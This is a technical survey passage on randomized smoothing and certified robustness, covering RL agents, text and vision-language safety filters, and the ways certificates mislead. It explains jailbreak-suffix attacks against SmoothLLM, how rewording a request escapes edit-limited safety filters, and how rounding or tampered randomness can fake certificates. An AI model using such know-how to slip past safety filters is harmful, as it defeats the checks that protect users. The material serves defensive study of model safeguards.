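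### Certifying single actions and searching for the worst reward

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead limits the attacker's perturbation to length ε at every step. Its agents estimate a Q-value for each action, the total future reward expected after taking it. CROP averages the Q-values over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation and chooses the action with the highest average. It then rescales the top two averages to between 0 and 1 and uses them in place of p_A and p_B in the standard formula to get a radius for that action.

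In Pong, this radius rises as the ball approaches the agent's paddle and is low when the ball heads for the opponent, probably because the Q-values are nearly equal when the choice of action hardly matters. The smallest radius in an episode therefore tends to come from an unimportant action, which makes a certificate for the whole sequence of actions unnecessarily weak.

CROP bounds the total reward even when actions change by searching a tree of possible games. At each state, the algorithm uses the radii to find every action that an attack of length ε could cause, follows them all, and returns the lowest total reward it finds. The bound also covers adaptive attackers, but it requires a deterministic game and applies to only one starting state. The search can take exponential time, so Wu and colleagues limited it to 200 steps in the Atari games and 10 in the pole-balancing and highway-driving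 tasks. On Freeway, the bound often equalled the reward under an actual attack, but on Pong it was above zero only for small σ and small ε.

The statistical confidence in these bounds also falls as the number of states that an attack could affect grows. Each such state carries a 5% chance of error, so Wu and colleagues give the overall confidence as 0.95 to the power of the number of these states, which is below one half at 14 states. They argue that attackers can usually perturb only a few steps, but their threat model allows perturbations at every step.

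CROP also has a faster bound, which applies median smoothing to the reward of the whole episode. This bound holds against adaptive attackers, although Wu and colleagues say that it doesn't. The bound uses the same noisy policy as Policy Smoothing, and an attack of length ε at each of H steps has a total length of at most ε√H, so Kumar and colleagues' theorem extends the bound to adaptive attackers without changing its value.

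The main weakness of the median bound is that it certifies only small perturbations. With 500 steps and 10,000 sampled episodes, it can't certify an ε above about 0.15σ. The values of σ that suited Pong were between 0.01 and 0.03, and even 0.03 allows little more than changing a single colour value by one level in each frame.

Later work tries to raise the certified reward or change its definition. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports tighter bounds than Policy Smoothing at larger budgets. Policy Smoothing's bound is already the best possible when the reward probabilities are known exactly, so the gain presumably comes from handling sampling error better. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to have a higher certified reward, because the certified reward is usually far below what the same agent earns without noise. *Certifying Lower Bounds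 for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) bounds an exponential utility of the reward, which can give bad outcomes extra weight.

### What to randomize in a text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each identified by a number. Adding Gaussian noise to these numbers is meaningless, because no token has the number 5,120.4 and neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated words. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, list synonym substitution, character noise and masking as the usual alternatives, all of which are forms of the discrete noise described earlier.

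Masking works like the random ablation of pixels. If the classifier bases each vote on 10 random words of a 100-word review, an attacker who changes 3 words can alter at most about 27% of the votes. The prediction is safe if p_A exceeds about 77%, but the classifier has to reach that level from only a tenth of the review.

A language model also converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, and smoothing can add Gaussian noise to these embeddings. The certified region is then a ball around them. Most points in the ball correspond to no text, and replacing a single word may move the embeddings outside it.

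### SmoothLLM and its assumption

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Some attacks do this by appending a string of odd-looking characters to the request. *SmoothLLM* (Robey et al., 2023) makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies fail to jailbreak the model. If a single copy fails with probability a, the probability of success is

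Σ C(N, t) × aᵗ × (1 − a)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

The difficulty is finding *a*. *SmoothLLM* assumes that the prompt is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once k or more characters of its suffix have changed. Under this assumption, *a* can be calculated from the probability that a random copy has at least k changed characters in the suffix.

For example, suppose a 200-character prompt ends in a 100-character suffix, and each copy has 10 changed characters. If k is 3, about 95% of copies are harmless, and a vote over 10 copies almost always stops the attack. If k is 6, only 37% are harmless, and the vote stops the attack about 30% of the time.

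This guarantee is much weaker than the Gaussian certificate because the user must know k for an attack that may not exist yet, and an attacker can search for a suffix with a large k. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) also finds that the assumption rarely holds. In its tests, attack success declined exponentially as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero.

It therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. With ε = 0.2 and k = 3, the share of harmless copies in the example falls from 95% to 76%, and the vote still succeeds about 98% of the time. But ε comes from measurements of known attacks, so the result doesn't bound the success rate of new attacks.

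### Judging generated answers

Language models generate text rather than class labels, and two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Seferis and colleagues therefore smooth vision-language models by adding noise to the image and converting each answer into a class. The class may be a robot command, a label of harmful or harmless, or a group of answers with the same meaning. To form these groups, a second language model, which they call an oracle, compares each new answer with the earlier ones.

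The certificate has to allow for the oracle's mistakes. If the oracle wrongly assigns up to 5% of all answers to the top group, an observed share of 90% guarantees a true share of only 85%, and the radius falls from 1.28σ to 1.04σ. Seferis and colleagues prove that a valid radius exists when the oracle's error rate is below one half, provided that there are only two groups and every error swaps one for the other, but open-ended answers can easily form more than two groups. The certificate also covers only changes to the image, not edits to the question.

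### Image and text together

Some content is harmful only in combination, such as a hateful meme that pairs a harmless picture with a harmless sentence. Delattre and colleagues certify a safety filter for such content against an attacker who changes both the image and the text. They add Gaussian noise to the image, clean it with a denoiser, and replace text tokens at random with probability β.

Separate certificates for the image and the text can't simply be combined, because each assumes that the other input is unchanged. An attack could stay within both limits and still change the result. The joint worst-case classifier orders noisy inputs by the product of their image and text density ratios. For each possible noisy text, its decision region is a half-space in the image, and a single number sets all the boundaries. The certifier finds this number by solving one equation, which takes less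 than a second.

The filter doesn't use a majority vote. It flags an input as unsafe if the share of noisy copies labelled unsafe exceeds a threshold τ of 0.000046, or about one in 22,000. This greatly enlarges the certified radius. For an image-only attack the radius is

σ × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)),

where p_A is the share labelled unsafe and Φ⁻¹(τ) is about −3.91. With σ = 1.0 and a p_A of 53%, the radius is 3.99, whereas a majority vote would give 0.08.

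Delattre and colleagues tested LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language safety filter, on 400 memes that it considered unsafe only as a combination. They report averages for the 100 that at least one method could certify:

| Certificate | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 (with one appended token) | 3.07 |

Joint certification therefore lowers the average budget slightly when the attacker can only append text. When the attacker may change tokens anywhere, the average budget falls from 1.02 tokens to 0.33. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the average number of certified appended tokens from 2.3 to 4.0 but reduced the share of memes certified from 82% to 59%.

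The low threshold can also make unsafe inputs hard to detect in practice. If an attacker pushes the unsafe share down to just above τ, the certificate still holds, but a run with 10,000 noisy copies will contain no unsafe vote about 63% of the time. A 99% chance of seeing at least one unsafe vote requires about 100,000 copies. Even 10,000 copies took 156 seconds on an H100 GPU for the image-only certificate and about 500 seconds for the full joint one. A safe input also avoids being flagged only if almost all of its noisy copies are classified as safe, and Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing lowers the filter's accuracy.

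### Why an edit limit doesn't cover a rephrased request

The joint certificate covers an average of a third of a token for changes anywhere in the text. Rewording a prompt can take far more than that. Changing "Explain how to pick a lock" to "What would a locksmith do to open a door without the key" takes ten word edits, although both are requests for much the same thing.

Better noise or more samples can't close this gap, because edit distance ignores meaning. Six replacements can turn any six-word sentence into any other, so a filter certified for six replacements would have to give "Explain how to pick a lock" the same label as "Explain how to bake a cake". Covering rephrasings but not unrelated requests would require a threat model based on meaning, which none of these methods has.

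## What does a certificate guarantee, and how can it mislead?

For the stop sign photograph, with 930 of 1,000 votes, σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, CERTIFY returns the class "stop sign" and a radius of 0.32. This means that g returns "stop sign" for every image within an ℓ2 distance of 0.32 from the photograph, unless the noise in this one run was misleading, which has a probability of at most 0.1%. It does not mean that 99.9% of certificates are true, that the deployed system will return "stop sign", or that the photograph shows a stop sign. The guarantee can also fail if the software ignores rounding, draws poor random numbers or discards uncertain votes.

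### One run on one input

The failure probability applies to each run separately. In 10,000 runs at α = 0.001, CERTIFY issues at most ten false certificates on average, and if the runs are independent, the chance of more than 21 is below 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues call their results "approximate" certified accuracies because they count the images that CERTIFY certified, which may include some on which g is not robust. The difference is at most 0.1 percentage points on average, which hardly matters in a table of accuracies.

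The actual number of false certificates is probably well below ten. An unlucky run usually overestimates p_A only slightly, and the true radius of a real network is often much larger than the radius that p_A alone can prove. The stated radius may therefore be correct even when the bound on p_A is wrong.

However, α is a share of all runs, not just those that issue a certificate. If CERTIFY abstains on 9,950 of 10,000 inputs, ten false certificates would make up a fifth of the 50 it issues. If f split its votes evenly between two classes on every input, CERTIFY would still issue up to ten certificates on average, all of them unfounded.

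Choosing among runs also breaks the guarantee, so a vendor who reruns CERTIFY until it returns a good radius cannot honestly report α = 0.001. On an input with evenly split votes, one run has up to a 0.1% chance of producing a certificate, but 1,000 runs with fresh noise have up to a 63% chance of producing at least one.

A user who wants a 99.9% chance that *all* 10,000 certificates are true can set α to 0.0000001 for each run. With 100,000 samples, this lowers the cap on the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

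Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, propose saving time by drawing the noise once and reusing it for every image. Each certificate's failure probability stays the same, but the failures are no longer independent. The expected number of false certificates is still at most ten in 10,000, but one unlucky draw could produce many at once. Reuse is also valid only if the images were chosen without knowledge of the noise.

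### The classifier that users actually query

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, but a deployed system may estimate g's prediction by a vote over only 100 noisy copies of the input. When the vote is close, the system can return a different class from g, even inside the certified radius.

In the earlier half-space example with a radius of 0.64, the correct class still has a probability of about 53% after a perturbation of length 0.6. A system that returns the most common of 100 labels would get the wrong class in about 23% of runs and a tie in another 6%. PREDICT returns the wrong class in fewer than one run in 20,000. It nearly always abstains on such close votes, so it rarely returns the correct class either.

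If CERTIFY has certified an image and an attacker then alters it within the radius, PREDICT can return a different class only if the certificate is false or PREDICT errs. The combined chance of these errors is at most 0.2% when both procedures use α = 0.001. This bound holds only if the attacker can't predict the noise PREDICT will use. An attacker who knew the 100 noise vectors in advance could search for an altered image that makes PREDICT return a different class with those vectors.

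The figure also applies only to a single query. Just inside the radius, where the vote is almost tied, PREDICT with 100 samples returns the wrong class in about 0.04% of runs. An attacker who can submit the same image 1,000 times has about a 35% chance of getting the wrong class at least once.

### Stable but wrong

Even a perfect certificate for g would show only that g's answer is stable. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) base their criticism of the field on this point in *Position*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. Their first theorem states that a certificate of a given size may belong to a correct or an incorrect class. The existence of a certificate alone therefore cannot show whether somebody has attacked the input.

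Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts the same class for every input with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the formula certifies a radius of 0.34 everywhere, although the classifier ignores its input. They grant that this may appear obvious. But papers often describe the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the starting point is clean and correctly classified. Researchers can check whether the answer is right on a test set, where the labels are known, but a deployed system has no labels to check against.

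An attacked image can have a larger certified radius than the original. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and an image lies 0.4 from it, on the correct side. If an attacker moves the image 1.0 straight across the boundary, it ends up 0.6 from the boundary on the wrong side. Apart from sampling error, smoothing certifies a radius of 0.4 for the original and 0.6 for the attacked image, and both certificates are true.

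Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, produced such certificates for real networks. Their attack doesn't limit the norm of the alteration, but keeps it smooth and the colours roughly in balance so that a person hardly notices it. It also pushes the classifier to assign the same wrong class to the noisy copies of the altered image. In one example, the smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and certified a large radius. Among CIFAR-10 images on which the classifier did not abstain, the less restricted version of the attack always succeeded, and a version limited to greyscale changes did so 98.5% of the time.

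The table gives the average certified radii.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Altered, mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues say that the altered images have larger radii on average. Their results support this on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they support it only at σ = 0.25, and by a small margin. They tried ten of the 999 possible wrong classes for each ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. Either way, a user can't rely on attacked images having small radii. Cullen and colleagues call that expectation a heuristic without theoretical backing, and the CIFAR-10 results contradict it.

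These attacks don't refute any certificate, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge. If two images get different labels, their certified balls can't overlap, so the images are at least the sum of the two radii apart. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average radii imply that the alterations had a typical length of at least 1.12, if the averages cover the same images and g classified the originals correctly. The altered images therefore lay outside the certified balls of the originals. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked a deterministic defence in the same way, so the problem is not specific to sampling.

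*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius that CERTIFY returns around the *attacked* image. The paper constructs regions of inputs that a base network provably misclassifies. One region for a CIFAR-10 network contained about 10⁵⁷³ distinct images. Examples from these regions were significantly more effective against smoothing than the individual attacks the method started from, presumably because added noise is less likely to push an image out of a large misclassified region.

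### Rounding in the radius

All the proofs so far assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for inputs that lie just inside the computed radius but change the classifier's answer. They began with linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. The search found such inputs for about half of their random classifiers, because rounding had made the computed radius slightly too large. When they also ruled out rounding errors in the length of the perturbation, the share fell to about 5%. The radius was often too large by only a tiny amount, around the 13th decimal place for one MNIST image.

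Jin and colleagues report violations of randomized smoothing certificates on up to 21% of certified MNIST images at α = 0.001, but rounding is probably not the main cause. The 21% figure comes from σ = 7.0 and 100 samples. With 10,000 samples at the same noise level, the rate fell to 4.8%, and at σ = 1.0 it was 0.05%. More samples reduce sampling error but not rounding error. Jin and colleagues also tried 1,000 altered versions of each image and counted the attack as successful if any one changed the sampled prediction, which gave many opportunities for a chance success. They acknowledge that they did not study how the attack's success relates to the failure probability.

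The proposed repair is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The user then reports the lower bound on the radius. For the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Subtracting a small fixed margin from the radius would not be enough in general, because rounding errors grow with the number of operations.

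### Rounding in the noisy copies

Interval arithmetic protects the calculation of the radius, but the noisy copies have a more serious weakness. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the sum to the nearest number it can store. The possible results depend on the original value, so a noisy copy may contain a little information about the original image.

Voráček and Hein built a classifier that only detects this trace. Given a single number as input, it outputs "yes" if the noisy value appears to have come from 210/255. With σ = 0.5, it outputs "yes" for all noisy copies of 210/255 but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. Smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255 with a simple confidence bound, and 1.9 with the Clopper–Pearson bound. Both radii include 0, which is only 0.82 away, but the smoothed classifier outputs "no" there.

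The proof fails here because it relies on the noisy copies of the two images overlapping, as they do with real numbers. Voráček and Hein found that, on a computer, changing a pixel value by up to 2/255 can make at least 1% of the original value's noisy versions impossible to produce from the new value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If half of them change in this way, the chance that a noisy copy of the first image could also have come from the second is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about two in ten million. A classifier that exploits this can behave in unrelated ways at the two images, so its votes at one give almost no information about its votes at the other.

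Voráček and Hein used the effect to construct a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, grouped into two classes, even though every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The basic test for the trace needs only linear layers and ReLU units, which are common building blocks of neural networks. Voráček and Hein compare the danger to the diesel scandal, in which car makers' software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. A dishonest company that knew the test set could similarly obtain false certificates for its classifier.

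There is no sign that ordinary networks exploit rounding by accident. Replacing the usual procedure with a sound one changed a CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy on 500 images by at most 0.4 percentage points at every noise level and radius tested.

The sound procedure works as follows for images with 256 levels per value:

1. Treat the rounding of each noisy value to a whole level as part of the base classifier.
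2. Compute in advance, with as many digits as necessary, the probability of each possible rounded value.
3. Draw a random 64-bit integer for each pixel value and look up the rounded value that it stands for.

The procedure never adds a rounded Gaussian draw to a rounded pixel value, so rounding leaves no trace in the noisy copy. It assumes only a source of fair coin tosses. In the example with 210/255, it certifies a radius of 0.6, below the true distance of 0.82. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.82 seconds with the usual procedure, 9.87 seconds with this one if the user draws the noise once for all images, and 31.7 seconds with fresh noise for each image. For ImageNet with 10,000 samples, the corresponding times are 8.65, 8.67 and 129 seconds.

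### Random numbers and hidden memory

A certificate also assumes that the noise follows the expected random distribution. Software draws this noise from a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a short starting value into a long, random-looking sequence. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes two attacks on randomized smoothing by someone who can influence this generator. The attacker replaces the expected noise distribution with a different one, so the certificates are no longer valid. With default settings, the official randomness test suite of NIST, the US standards agency, did not detect the change.

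The reported radius can be wrong if the noise does not follow the assumed distribution. Suppose the generator halves the noise, so that σ is 0.25 when the user believes it is 0.5. A linear classifier then classifies more of the noisy samples correctly, and the formula multiplies the result by a σ that is twice the true value. The reported radius is therefore exactly double the true distance to the boundary. A user would notice this by measuring the noise, but subtler changes are harder to find.

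Smoothing also assumes that f answers each query independently of earlier ones. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards. CERTIFY would get a unanimous vote and return a large radius that later queries contradict. An auditor who can only query a vendor's model has no way to rule this out.

### Discarding uncertain votes

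A designer may also discard the noisy copies on which the network is unsure, because they tend to split the vote, and count only the confident ones. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that putting the resulting vote share into the usual formula can give a false certificate.

Suppose inputs lie on a line and σ = 1. The network answers "no" below 0 and "yes" above it, and its confidence exceeds 90% only below −1 and above 1. The system discards every noisy copy between −1 and 1. At the input −0.1, 18.4% of all copies land below −1 and 13.6% land above 1, so "no" gets 57.6% of the retained votes. For that share, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the vote is tied at 0, and at 0.01 the system answers "yes", even though that input is only 0.11 away.

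The theorem limits how fast the probability of a *fixed* set of noisy copies can change as the input moves. The copies that the system retains and labels "no" form such a set. Their share of the retained copies is a ratio whose denominator also changes with the input.

The repair keeps the discarded copies in the denominator. In the example, p_A is 0.184 and p_B is 0.136, and the full formula gives

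R = ½ × (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½ × (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1,

which is exactly the distance to the boundary. Khilji and colleagues call these probabilities joint masses, because each is the chance that a copy is both retained and given a certain label. The classifier's answers stay the same, since dividing all the counts by the same number doesn't change their order. No extra network runs are necessary.

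The correction can be large. If the filter discards nine in ten noisy copies and one of two classes gets 90% of the rest, the usual formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. The joint masses are only 0.09 and 0.01, which give a valid radius of 0.49σ. Without the joint masses, a high vote share does not in general guarantee any positive radius. Khilji and colleagues show that for any share below 100%, some filter puts the decision boundary arbitrarily close to the input.

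The usual formula remains valid after filtering if the retained copies fill a convex region, such as a box. A confidence filter typically does not meet this condition, because it retains a separate region for each class, with a gap between them.

Khilji and colleagues then audited the released CIFAR-10 model of AuditVotes, a 2026 method that keeps only noisy copies with a confidence above 0.9. They used σ = 0.25 and 10,000 samples per image. The table gives the percentage of images with a correct label and a radius above 0.5. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set for the same ten classes.

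| Test set | Radius from the retained votes | Valid radius, same classifier | Smoothing without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.07 | 32.02 | 39.17 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 44.14 | 17.52 | 23.95 |

The filter caused a loss of seven percentage points on CIFAR-10, although it had appeared to add 21. When Khilji and colleagues tuned the confidence threshold using valid certificates, they found that not filtering worked best.

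An image without a valid certificate may still be robust, so the gap between 60% and 32% does not mean that 28% of the images had false certificates. To find definite failures, Khilji and colleagues selected 128 images without looking at the model's output and searched for label changes inside the reported radii. They found 12 and confirmed each with fresh samples. The changes occurred at 86% to 99% of a cautious estimate of the reported radius. They caution that 12 in 128 is not an estimate for the whole dataset. The 12 failures do show that this error, unlike the rounding failures, affects a real network and not only an artificial example. The mistake resembles choosing σ separately for each input, since in both cases something that the proof holds fixed changes with the input.

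### Are certificates security theatre?

Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security", especially for users who don't know the technical details. They worry that a company that believes its model is certified will neglect other protections. They also argue that certificates can help attackers, because an attacker who knows the radius knows where not to look for adversarial examples. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports an attack that uses this information to find the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks, with a median perturbation more than 10% smaller. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

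Keeping the radii secret helps mainly when outsiders can query the model but not inspect it, because anyone with a copy of the model can run CERTIFY and compute them. An attacker may use the radii to find a smaller perturbation, but it will still lie outside the certified radius.

Certificates do restrict an attacker whose changes are limited to a known ℓ2 length. In the ImageNet results for σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier g labelled 66.7% of unaltered images correctly and was certified at radius 0.5 on 49.4%. An attacker limited to length 0.5 therefore can't change g's answer on about three quarters of the images g labels correctly, apart from the few false certificates that α allows. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant against such an attacker.

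A certificate for an image *as received* is useful too. If its radius exceeds the size of the largest perturbation the attacker can make, g would have given the original image the same label. The label may still be wrong, but not because of the attack. Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable and actionable information is the absence of a certificate. That seems too strong when the size of the attacker's perturbations is limited.

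In most applications, nothing enforces the limit on the size of an attacker's change. Suppose a system accepts an ImageNet picture only if its certified radius is at least 0.5, and the original picture also has a radius of 0.5. To get a wrong label accepted, an attacker must then make a change of length at least 1.0, twice the minimum without the rule. But changing every pixel value by one step out of 255 already gives a length of about 1.5, and nobody would see it. The rule also rejects many unaltered pictures.

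Cullen and colleagues agree in principle that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make people complacent. Their paper doesn't measure what users of certified models believe. Jin and colleagues knew of no deployed system with certified robustness in 2022, so there was little to measure at the time. The charge of theatre would be fair against a product that advertises guaranteed robustness without stating the norm and the radius, but it is much weaker against a system whose operator states both and keeps its other defences.

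## How does smoothing compare with deterministic certification?

Deterministic methods compute a certificate from the network's own weights, so an unlucky sample can't make it false. For ordinary networks, there are three main families: exact solvers, bound propagation, and networks built with a known Lipschitz constant. (Levine and Feizi's threshold method for ℓ1 attacks is deterministic too, but it is a form of smoothing.)

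### Exact solvers and bound propagation

An exact solver treats the network and the permitted perturbations as a system of constraints and searches for a perturbed input that gets a different label. If none exists, the prediction is robust. The solver checks one perturbation size at a time, so finding the radius takes repeated runs. Brau and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. According to Massena and colleagues, even leading verification competitions include only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters.

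Bound propagation is faster but less precise than exact verification. It uses the range of values each input can take to compute a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the final ranges guarantee that the top class always scores highest, the prediction cannot change for any input in the original range.

The ranges are usually too wide. Suppose an attacker can change inputs a and b by up to 0.1 each. Two units in the first layer compute a + b and a − b, so each can change by up to 0.2. If a unit in the next layer adds them, simple bound propagation allows a change of 0.4. But the sum is 2a, which can change by only 0.2. The method treats the two units as if they varied independently, though they share inputs, and the excess width builds up with depth. A network can be trained to have tight ranges, but this restricts what it can learn.

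In 2019, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with three deterministic ℓ2 methods. The strongest was a bound-based training method that Wong and colleagues had published in 2018. On CIFAR-10, smoothing a 110-layer network gave higher certified accuracy than that method at every radius. When both methods used the same small network, smoothing still gave higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attributed this advantage to the bound-based training, because Wong and colleagues had reported that it constrains networks so heavily that many weights become zero.

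### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz network is designed to be easy to analyze. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can't either, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The certified ℓ2 radius is then the gap between the top two scores divided by √2. For example, a gap of 0.6 certifies a radius of 0.42. Computing the radius takes one forward pass.

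This bound is loose if the layers shrink most distances. An orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input, preserves distances, so researchers try to keep the weight matrices orthogonal during training. Most methods convert free parameters into an orthogonal matrix at every step, which takes extra computation.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, adjust the orthogonal matrices directly, multiplying each one by a small rotation at every update, which keeps it orthogonal. The exact rotation is a matrix exponential, but for small updates the first few terms of its series are accurate enough. Once per pass through the training data, the method removes the accumulated error by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

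Convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, are harder to constrain. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel (with wrap-around at the edges) preserves distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which means it merely shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore has no learned convolutions. It shifts one sixteenth of its channels in each of four directions and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images falls from 85% to 62%.

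This design allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, while the earlier Lipschitz networks they compared against had 51 to 86 million. Larger networks did better on ImageNet. In tests on 400 of its classes, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling the number of parameters raised accuracy on unaltered images from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding training images generated by a diffusion model helped.

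### Certified accuracy at the same ℓ2 radius

Smoothing and Lipschitz papers both report ImageNet results at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. For CIFAR-10, Lipschitz papers typically use radii up to 108/255 (0.42), while smoothing papers use 0.25 and 0.5. The table compares Lipschitz results at 0.42 with smoothing results at 0.5, which slightly favours the Lipschitz networks. LiResNet and AOL are earlier Lipschitz networks.

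| Dataset and method | Extra data | Radius | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | No | 1.0 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | No | 1.0 | 22.4 |
| Smoothing, noise augmentation | No | 1.0 | 37.2 |
| Smoothing, best specialized training up to 2022 | No | 1.0 | 44.6 |
| Smoothing, diffusion denoiser | Yes | 1.0 | 54.3 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
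| AOL, 136 million parameters | No | 0.42 | 49.0 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | No | 0.42 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Generated images | 0.42 | 55.8 |
| Smoothing, SmoothAdv | No | 0.5 | 58 |
| Smoothing, denoiser and fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | No | 0.5 | 63.8 |
| Smoothing, denoiser and fine-tuned ViT | Yes | 0.5 | 65.5 |

Smoothing is clearly ahead of deterministic certification on both datasets. On ImageNet, a smoothed 50-layer network with about 25 million parameters, trained with the simplest method, certifies far more images than LipNeXt does with two billion. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised its certified accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. At that rate, it would need about eleven more doublings to match the 50-layer network.

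Smoothing still certifies more images than LipNeXt at small radii. A separate LipNeXt model, trained for radius 0.14, certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images at that radius. Smoothing with noise augmentation certifies 49.4% at radius 0.5, a radius 3.5 times as large. Hu and colleagues call their results state of the art, but their tables compare LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz networks.

The rows are not an equal comparison because the methods use different training data. The classifier paired with the ImageNet denoiser was pretrained on a larger image collection, as was the ViT. It is less clear whether the generated images used for LipNeXt count as extra data. If their generator was trained only on CIFAR-10, they add no more outside data than the Wide-ResNet's denoiser, which was also trained only on CIFAR-10.

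Smoothing papers often test few ImageNet images because certification is slow. With 500 images, a certified accuracy of 37% has a standard error of about two points, far less than the 15-point gap to LipNeXt. Hedayatnia and colleagues reported 64% at radius 1.0, but they tested only 100 images, so the table leaves out their result. Smoothing certificates also have a failure probability of up to 0.1% per image, which barely affects the comparison.

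The biggest difference is computation. LipNeXt needs one forward pass to certify an image, while standard smoothing needs about 100,000. Even if one LipNeXt pass took a hundred times as long as a pass through the 50-layer network, certification would still be a thousand times faster. The ratio is smaller when the user only needs a yes or no at a preset radius, because Voráček's betting method then needs far fewer samples. A table of certified accuracies requires only these yes-or-no answers.

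### Certified accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks

Bound propagation suits ℓ∞ attacks because an ℓ∞ limit gives each input value its own range. Smoothing still did better in Blum and colleagues' 2020 comparison on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

Bound-based training has since caught up with smoothing. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) used a solver to check their trained networks and certified about 63% of images at 2 steps and 35% at 8 steps. Smoothing does about as well at 2 steps, which require an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, since the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet in the table above certifies 63.8% of images at radius 0.5. At 8 steps, smoothing certifies only about a quarter of images, about ten points below bound-based training.

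The comparison is different on ImageNet, where solvers and bound propagation are very hard to apply because the networks are so large. Smoothing certifies roughly 40% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, slightly less than the radius needed to cover a one-step change to every pixel value.

### Speed on the same network

The methods in the ℓ2 table differ in both their networks and their certificates. Massena and colleagues compared the certificates alone by applying the Lipschitz bound and SegCertify, the smoothing method for segmentation, to the same Lipschitz segmentation network. They used each to certify the share of correctly labelled pixels at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. For each number of samples, they chose the best of seven noise levels for SegCertify. On 128-by-128-pixel photographs of pets, SegCertify needed more than 1,000 samples to do better than the Lipschitz bound and took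 about 2,000 times as long.

Part of the Lipschitz bound's advantage comes from limiting how far the whole list of pixel scores can move, so the attacker has to divide one budget among the pixels. To change a set of labels, the perturbation's squared length must be at least the sum of the squared radii of those pixels. If every pixel has a radius of 0.01, a perturbation of length 0.1 can change at most 100 of them. SegCertify instead assumes that the attacker can use the full budget against every pixel.

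The experiment favours the Lipschitz certificate, since the network was designed for it. Even so, smoothing eventually proved more robustness than the Lipschitz bound did, so the bound understates how robust the network is.

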